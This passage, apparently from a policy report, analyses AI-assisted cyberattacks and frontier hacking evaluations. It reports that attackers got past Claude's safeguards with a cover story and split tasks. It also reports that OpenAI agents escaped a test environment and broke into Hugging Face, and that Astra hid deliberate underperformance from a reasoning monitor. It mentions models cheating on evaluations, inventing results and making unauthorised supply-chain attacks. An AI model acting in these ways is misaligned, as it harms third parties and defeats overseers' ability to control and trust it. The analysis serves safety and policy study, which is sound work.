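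Gaps in monitoring and reporting distort the public record of AI-assisted attacks. Developers can see only how their own models are used, and nobody monitors an open-weight model that an attacker runs on their own computer. Attackers hide their methods, and victims have little reason to announce an attack that failed. The best-documented cases are therefore mostly those that a developer happened to catch and chose to publish.

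### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic found the activity in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

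The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their scaffold split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to copies of Claude. The model explored networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate.

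Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times arrived several per second, but it published no calculation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time. But time is a poor measure of who did the difficult part, since ordinary scanning programs also run for hours unattended. The estimate also covers only tactical work, which excludes choosing the targets and probably building the scaffold.

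Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that several academics doubted the high figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency, and pointed to the errors that people had to correct. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the individual attacks trivial but was worried by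 how much of the sequence the model had run itself.

Security practitioners complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

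Anthropic conceded part of this, telling reporters that effective AI-driven attacks still need skilled people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. It had also notified the affected organisations and the authorities, but that doesn't help outsiders check the 80% to 90% figure. Still, there is less disagreement about what happened than the argument suggests. Mitrokotsa describes the AI mapping networks and writing exploits while people supervised the critical decisions, which is close to Anthropic's description.

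### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better picture of how attackers usually use AI than a single campaign can. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques for every stage from scouting a target to damaging it.

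| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other computers in the network) | 6.5% |

Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare tools, and seldom to find their way around a network they had entered. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) emphasised a shift towards later stages of an attack. Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery (listing the user accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing (tricking people with fake messages) fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and say the preference for early stages remained stable throughout.

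Anthropic's risk scores changed more, with the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rising from 33% to 56%. Anthropic devised the score itself, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample can't show how common misuse is or how fast it is growing.

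The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its scaffold let Claude carry an attack from one stage to the next, and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for that. A count of techniques is therefore a poor measure of this ability, which simulated networks test.

### What breach statistics add

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). Its section on attackers' use of AI relies on 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's analysis.

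Verizon checked how original the AI-assisted malware was. theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. Attackers mostly got help with methods they could already have copied from someone else. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system.

Verizon also found that 31% of all breaches began with an exploited software flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials, which are now at 13% according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) links this to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. The 31% figure can't establish that link because it measures how intruders got in, not whether AI helped them.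 Verizon also notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest models were released.

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's estimate that attackers used AI in one in four breaches in 2026. That is up 56% from the year before, which implies about 16% in 2025. But IBM includes impersonation with faked audio or video, so a fake phone call can count as an AI attack even if people did all the hacking. Neither company's figures show how many breaches AI made possible.

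### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, both the victim of an intrusion and the developer of the models involved published accounts of it. The victim, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

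Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was responsible. They thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. They were working on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and broke in to look for the answers.

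The models got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they gained access to the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face on 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

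OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI's investigators found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and only then realised that the break-in had come from their own test.

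Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and its staff shut the agents out, but only after they had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its response had been too slow. It also had trouble getting help from commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. Its staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

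The two accounts agree on the main point, that agents carried out a long attack on a real company's network with no person directing them. OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings". This case supports that conclusion, but few criminals could reproduce the conditions. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, agents in many separate test runs shared what they found, and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident. It says its later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

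### Did AI help steal $6.3 billion?

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and people quickly blamed AI. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote that AI use was unconfirmed but likely, because the attackers had beaten such a well-protected exchange. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "making hacking so much easier now".

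The Binance hack began in June, according to the company's investigation, which was published on 3 November and is recounted in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). An employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team that develops its wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters and sent another engineer a test assignment containing malicious code. In October, they used that engineer's computer to misuse one of Binance's internal AI tools.

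In Binance's account, AI was therefore both something an employee wanted to install and a tool the company already had. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, thinks the company's AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal explains that the attackers used it on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords, and Segal said that "none of it required a model".

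Segal's argument is a good answer to Lee's inference, because the attackers' success against a difficult target is not evidence of AI if ordinary deception can explain it. But the argument doesn't show that the attackers worked without AI. The most common use of Claude in Anthropic's sample was writing malware, which an attacker can do long before touching the victim's network. Binance can examine the malicious assignment and the commands sent to its own AI tool, but it may never learn whether a model helped to write the assignment or the recruiters' messages. An AI developer could tell only if the thieves had used its model and it could connect their account to the theft.

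Someone compiling statistics could reasonably count this theft as an AI attack or leave it out, depending on the definition. It counts if the term covers any attack that involves an AI tool. Nothing that Binance has published shows that it meets a narrower definition, under which people could not have carried out the attack without AI. The hacking tests described earlier don't help to classify it, because they measure how well a model attacks, not how much damage an intruder can do with an AI tool that the victim has trusted with access.

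Segal also pointed out that companies may learn of such attacks late because employees who suspect that a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance.

### Why observed attacks look less advanced than the tests

The 2025 espionage campaign was roughly consistent with test results from the time, when models still struggled with long attacks. Claude could carry out individual steps quickly, but people approved the move from one stage to the next and dealt with the results it invented. Most of the roughly 30 targets were apparently not breached.

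The Hugging Face incident is also consistent with the test results, since a model had completed one of AISI's long simulated attacks for the first time three months earlier. The incident adds evidence about defenders, which those simulations didn't include. Monitoring systems raised alarms at both companies, but staff at OpenAI misjudged the alarms and staff at Hugging Face stopped the agents too late. Staff defending a real network therefore failed to prevent a serious break-in, although one incident can't show how often defenders would succeed.

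Known criminal use is further behind. Models could already find zero-days by the time the study of banned accounts ended, but attackers in the study mostly wanted help with malware, much of it apparently conventional. Lee cites one of the exceptions, a case that Google published in September 2026 in which an attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

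Delay is the best-supported explanation for the difference. Anthropic's sample ends in March 2026 and Verizon's breach data in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so neither dataset covers attackers' use of the models that raised test results most sharply. Investigations also take time, and so can attacks. The Binance theft began with an intrusion more than four months before the money disappeared.

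Attackers' habits probably matter too. Thieves who can get in with a fake job offer have little need for a zero-day, and the low share of unusual techniques in Verizon's report suggests that many attackers use AI to speed up familiar ones. Cost is a weaker explanation. The espionage group relied mainly on free security tools, and successful attacks on AISI's simulated networks have been cheap. Building a good scaffold may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the model, since the scaffold distinguished the most dangerous group in Anthropic's data.

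The evidence on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have stopped them. The espionage group, however, got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story and kept going until Anthropic noticed the pattern of requests. Safeguards on commercial models also do not stop attackers who use open-weight models.

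All of these explanations are hard to test because it is difficult to tell what carried out an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and still could not identify the model. If OpenAI had not recognised its own agents, the incident would probably have been counted in the statistics as the work of unknown criminals. The small number of confirmed AI-run attacks is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though the lack of information is not evidence that they are common.

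## How companies turn results into release decisions

Developers must decide whether to release a model before attackers have had access to it, so they rely on tests rather than records of real attacks. The largest developers have published frameworks that link test results to protective measures. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the ability levels that the framework describes.

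### From a threshold to a decision

Such a framework starts with capability thresholds, levels of ability defined in advance at which the developer commits to stronger protections. The developer then chooses tests that could show that a model has reached a threshold. For some risks, OpenAI also sets a warning score. On a test of virology knowledge, that score is 31%, about what a human expert at the 80th percentile achieved. The hacking thresholds are written descriptions, so people have to judge whether the results fit them.

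Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff write an internal report on the safeguards. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release, and the company publishes a summary.

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, OpenAI warned that future models might develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy espionage. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

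The two levels overlap, since a zero-day exploit against a well-defended system could be evidence for either. Critical differs mainly in requiring the model to work alone and, under the zero-day condition, to succeed against many systems. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many, or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. A Critical rating also requires safeguards earlier, while the model is still in development and only OpenAI's staff can use it.

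Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels. Digital Watch describes level 3 as covering models that could meaningfully assist people who want to cause significant harm, and puts Claude Mythos Preview at or near that level for hacking. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and reports on the risk from its models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets its cyber threshold by uplift, meaning whether a model helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. OpenAI's Critical level is easier to test than uplift because it concerns autonomy, which testers can demonstrate without trials on people.

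### Astra from first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

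Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing the release of a model because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI also halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, including part of Astra's training. Its September account links this halt to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's earlier *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. When it was published on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and a significant number of other jobs had not resumed. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. If it flagged a likely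 breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, compares Daybreak Blue with the standard access given to ordinary customers. When asked to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated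 attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. But even Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of a broader set of hacking requests, many of which presumably went beyond defensive work.

These limits do little if users can get around them with the right prompt. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get past its refusals, and it refused 91.5% of those about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses programs that check conversations for harmful content and can block an answer. Four outside firms tried to defeat the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own automated search did find new bypasses, and the company then tried to block them.

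On 22 September, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, and rated it High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated both the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. The top rating had spread from OpenAI's best model to its cheaper line in eleven weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that both new models' refusals had become easier to get round, and that OpenAI's changes in response only partly solved the problem.

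### The evidence behind the Critical rating

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had stayed at High. When it released the model, OpenAI reported that Sol could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but in tests could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI had to establish whether Astra could carry out such attacks by itself.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show whether it met the condition about zero-days, because the benchmark gives the model a known flaw and the condition requires it to find new ones. Memory had also contributed to the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled.

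The expert-led tests matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a browser and an operating system's kernel, and standard research tools. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the search. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the kernel's protections within 12 hours.

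Other tests covered more systems. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software like that in its own systems, and nearly all of them required exploiting a zero-day. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. The testing company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Its zero-days included one that let it run its own code on servers running a popular database program. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and one of its browser attacks worked only because the testers had switched off the barrier that normally confines web content.

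Astra could exploit new flaws in many systems, and it had broken at least two hardened ones without guidance. It is a matter of judgement whether this amounts to "many hardened" systems, and a stricter reader could have kept Astra at High. OpenAI took the more cautious reading. A model that breaks a current browser and a hardened kernel in under two days each would probably succeed against other products too.

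AISI's later test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, fits the other condition better because the agents received only a goal and found their own route. But AISI published that result three months after the release, so it could support OpenAI's decision only in hindsight. AISI was also testing whether the models could break into one network, not whether they met OpenAI's threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview and staged access

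Anthropic had been more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April but did not release to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

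Anthropic reasoned that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that maintainers had so far repaired almost none of the flaws it had found. Anthropic also expected other developers, including less careful ones, to build similar models. Early access would give defenders time to make repairs first. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had previously restricted a new model in this way, and OpenAI was already preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

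The restriction soon covered only a small part of what was available. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, which Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called "deliberately more conservative". The same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security companies and researchers, so that it refused less and could analyse large programs in more depth, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI considers comparable to Anthropic's June model in hacking ability.

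Defenders therefore had about seven months between the Mythos announcement and the publication of an open-weight model of roughly the same class. In that time, overloaded maintainers patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A longer restriction would have helped only if maintainers could have kept patching.

Astra was the better of the two models at hacking, yet it got the wider release. OpenAI could justify this because it restricted certain uses of Astra, whereas Anthropic restricted who could use its model at all. How widely a developer releases a highly rated model therefore depends on how far it trusts its safeguards. That trust is harder to justify than a claim about ability, because one working exploit proves that a model can write one, while failed attempts to bypass a safeguard don't prove that nobody will succeed.

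### How measurement faults reach the decision

Developers can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In one common form, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of the dangerous act. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. Such arguments depend on low test scores reflecting the model's actual ability. If a test rejects correct answers or stops the model too early, the model looks weaker than it is, and the case for safety looks stronger. Contamination makes the model look more capable than it is.

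OpenAI uses coding tests to judge whether a model could speed up AI research, another risk that its framework covers, so faulty tests can directly affect its release decisions. It dropped one set of engineering questions after finding that some could not be solved under the test conditions, and another test because scores were too close to the maximum. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments (78%), which was below the threshold that would suggest a High rating. Each task is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a few broken ones could put a model on the wrong side of that threshold.

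OpenAI found a similar fault in a hacking benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. The benchmark's grading program could not reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered, which limited the highest possible score. OpenAI replaced that step with an agent that traces the cause. AISI reports that it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate scores rather than limit them.

Deliberate underperformance may be the hardest fault to correct. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that underperformed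 in secret. These tests show that Astra can hide its ability when instructed to, but they don't show whether it would do so by choice.

These faults make a finding that a model is below a threshold much less reliable than a finding that it is above one. Astra's Critical rating rests partly on exploits that specialists saw working against real products, and neither a broken grader nor a model that holds back could have produced those. GPT-6 Sol's High rating in September depended on the absence of such exploits. Longer testing and better tools can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do.

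### The cost of each mistake

A developer can miss a dangerous ability, or it can restrict a model that would have done little harm. In the first case, attackers may get the model before the flaws it can find are fixed. OpenAI's planning covers cases such as a self-spreading exploit, an attack on industrial equipment, and a financial institution breach costing billions. Most of the people these would harm have no say in the release. Harm can also occur before release. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

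Unnecessary restrictions hurt defenders first. A maintainer with dozens of unconfirmed reports could use a model to write a harmless exploit for each and see which flaws are real. With standard access, Astra almost always fails to complete that task, so maintainers must apply for vetting or sort the reports by hand. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company accepts that the limits will block some legitimate defence. Such restrictions also harm the public, because flaws stay open for longer.

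A simple calculation shows why a developer might act when it merely "cannot rule out" a danger. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, M the cost of releasing such a model without restrictions, and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the cheaper choice on average if

pM > (1 − p)R, or p > R / (M + R).

If missing the ability would do nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless model, the developer should restrict the model once the probability that it has the ability exceeds 10%. Nobody knows how large these harms are, and the rule leaves out what defenders lose when a developer restricts a model that is dangerous. Still, the rule shows why waiting for proof can be a poor policy.

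A developer may also never learn whether it made a mistake. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a strong case that its AI posed a low risk of helping with biological and similar weapons. Digital Watch reports that more than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections may have been unnecessary or may have prevented harm that nobody can now observe.

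### Can companies judge themselves?

Critics object that the same company sets the threshold, tests the model, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and can change the rules afterwards. Anthropic's policy once included a stronger commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced this with a conditional approach that also takes competitors into account. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That may be correct, but any developer could make the same argument, and a commitment that lapses when a competitor moves ahead is least likely to hold under strong competition.

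OpenAI announced plans to revise its framework on 18 August, while it was still deciding how to rate Astra. It said it wanted to go beyond the existing rules, and the protections it had already added went further than its earlier practice. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders cannot fully check whether they did, because the standard sets no numerical threshold and the full report on the safeguards is confidential, as it could help attackers.

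Companies also have a commercial reason to make strong claims. News that Astra can break into well-protected systems is a warning, but it also makes the model more attractive to security companies choosing a tool. Anthropic published prices for Mythos Preview when it announced Project Glasswing. Digital Watch raises a related concern about the power Anthropic holds under Glasswing, where it finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model that finds them.

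The best argument that the ratings are not advertising is that they disrupted OpenAI's work. The company reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and a publicity campaign would not require it to stop training runs or use a fifth more computing power for monitoring. But the two-week halt and much of the new security work followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would have forced some changes under any framework. OpenAI also had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how much the rating delayed its release.

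Outside testing is a better safeguard against exaggeration. Irregular worked with OpenAI and praised its commitment to testing and security, but still published its finding that Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. That finding weakens OpenAI's case for the top rating, while AISI's Zero Energy results strengthen it. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so its results bear on the rating and not on OpenAI's claim that the public version was safe to release.

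Outside testers also had little time before the release. AISI found that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring by developers, but could not finish testing it as an agent. OpenAI released the model based on its own finding that Astra was its "most aligned model to date" and far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its permitted tasks. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two organisations used different tests, so both results may be accurate. But OpenAI had treated harmful action by the model itself as one of the two main risks of releasing Astra, and customers had been using the model for 25 days when AISI published its result.

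## How governments and legislators use the results

No US law required OpenAI to wait for AISI's findings before it released Astra. President Trump set up a federal review of new frontier models by executive order in June 2026, but it is voluntary, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governments have mostly used test results to argue for disclosure laws, warn businesses, compare foreign models with American ones and obtain promises from developers. Rough evidence can be enough for a useful warning, but a law that restricts a product needs better evidence because a mistake does more harm and takes longer to undo.

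### What Anthropic asked for, and what three states passed

In October 2024, Anthropic cited its models' coding scores and its red team's finding, and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It didn't explain how it had chosen that period, and a coding score can't determine a deadline. The choice looks reasonable in hindsight, since the eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026, about three weeks after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

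Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish safety policies like its own, stating their capability thresholds and the protections each one triggers. Developers would also have to publish risk evaluations of every new generation of models, and the law would include a way to check that their statements were true. Anthropic recognised that a company could meet these requirements by publishing a weak policy, so it also wanted regulation to encourage effective ones, though it was unsure how. It asked for simple rules that applied to the underlying model, because a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to regulate one by one. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

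The states acted first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53, a less strict bill enacted that September, as a "very light-touch" attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain many of the same duties. This history does not show that Anthropic's document caused the laws, but they can be compared with its proposals.

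All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins compare the laws' main terms:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
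| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, test for them and use outside evaluators. The law doesn't name a benchmark, set a score or prescribe a test. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can use a system card for this, like the one OpenAI published for Astra. The developer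 must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a developer may choose an easy test as long as its framework allows it and the published account is accurate. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that honestly reported a score lowered by a faulty grading program would probably not have broken the law.

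Illinois's law comes closest to the checking that Anthropic wanted. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor who has relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The developer pays for the audit, but payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require on-site reading and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

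The Illinois law requires an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without checking whether those tests could detect a dangerous model. Qualified auditors may also be scarce at first because, according to Latham & Watkins, financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit.

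When Anthropic's eighteen months ended, only California's law was in force, and Congress had passed no equivalent. The states have since required most of the disclosure that Anthropic asked for, and Illinois has added a form of verification. None of the three laws sets a minimum standard for the quality of a framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting the California experts' conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient".

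Anthropic has also become more wary of a weak federal law. In 2024 it said that federal regulation could override state rules. In a later policy framework, it argues that Congress should override them only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own proposal, and only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators.

### How the law defines dangerous hacking

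SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level assistance with biological and similar weapons is enough to qualify, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

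The cyber definition therefore concerns autonomy and largely leaves out uplift. If skilled hackers used a model to write exploits and stole $2 billion, but supervised each step, the theft would seem to fall outside it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 would be a borderline case even if it had caused that much damage, because people made only a few decisions in each attack but approved the important ones. The definition's advantage is that testers can measure autonomy directly in simulated networks, while trials of uplift are rare.

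SB 53's reporting rules are narrower still. They may not cover the best-documented case of AI agents attacking a real company by themselves, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or damage on the catastrophic scale, and neither company reported anything of the kind. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether escaping from a test environment is deception, so a developer could plausibly conclude that it had no duty to report the break-in.

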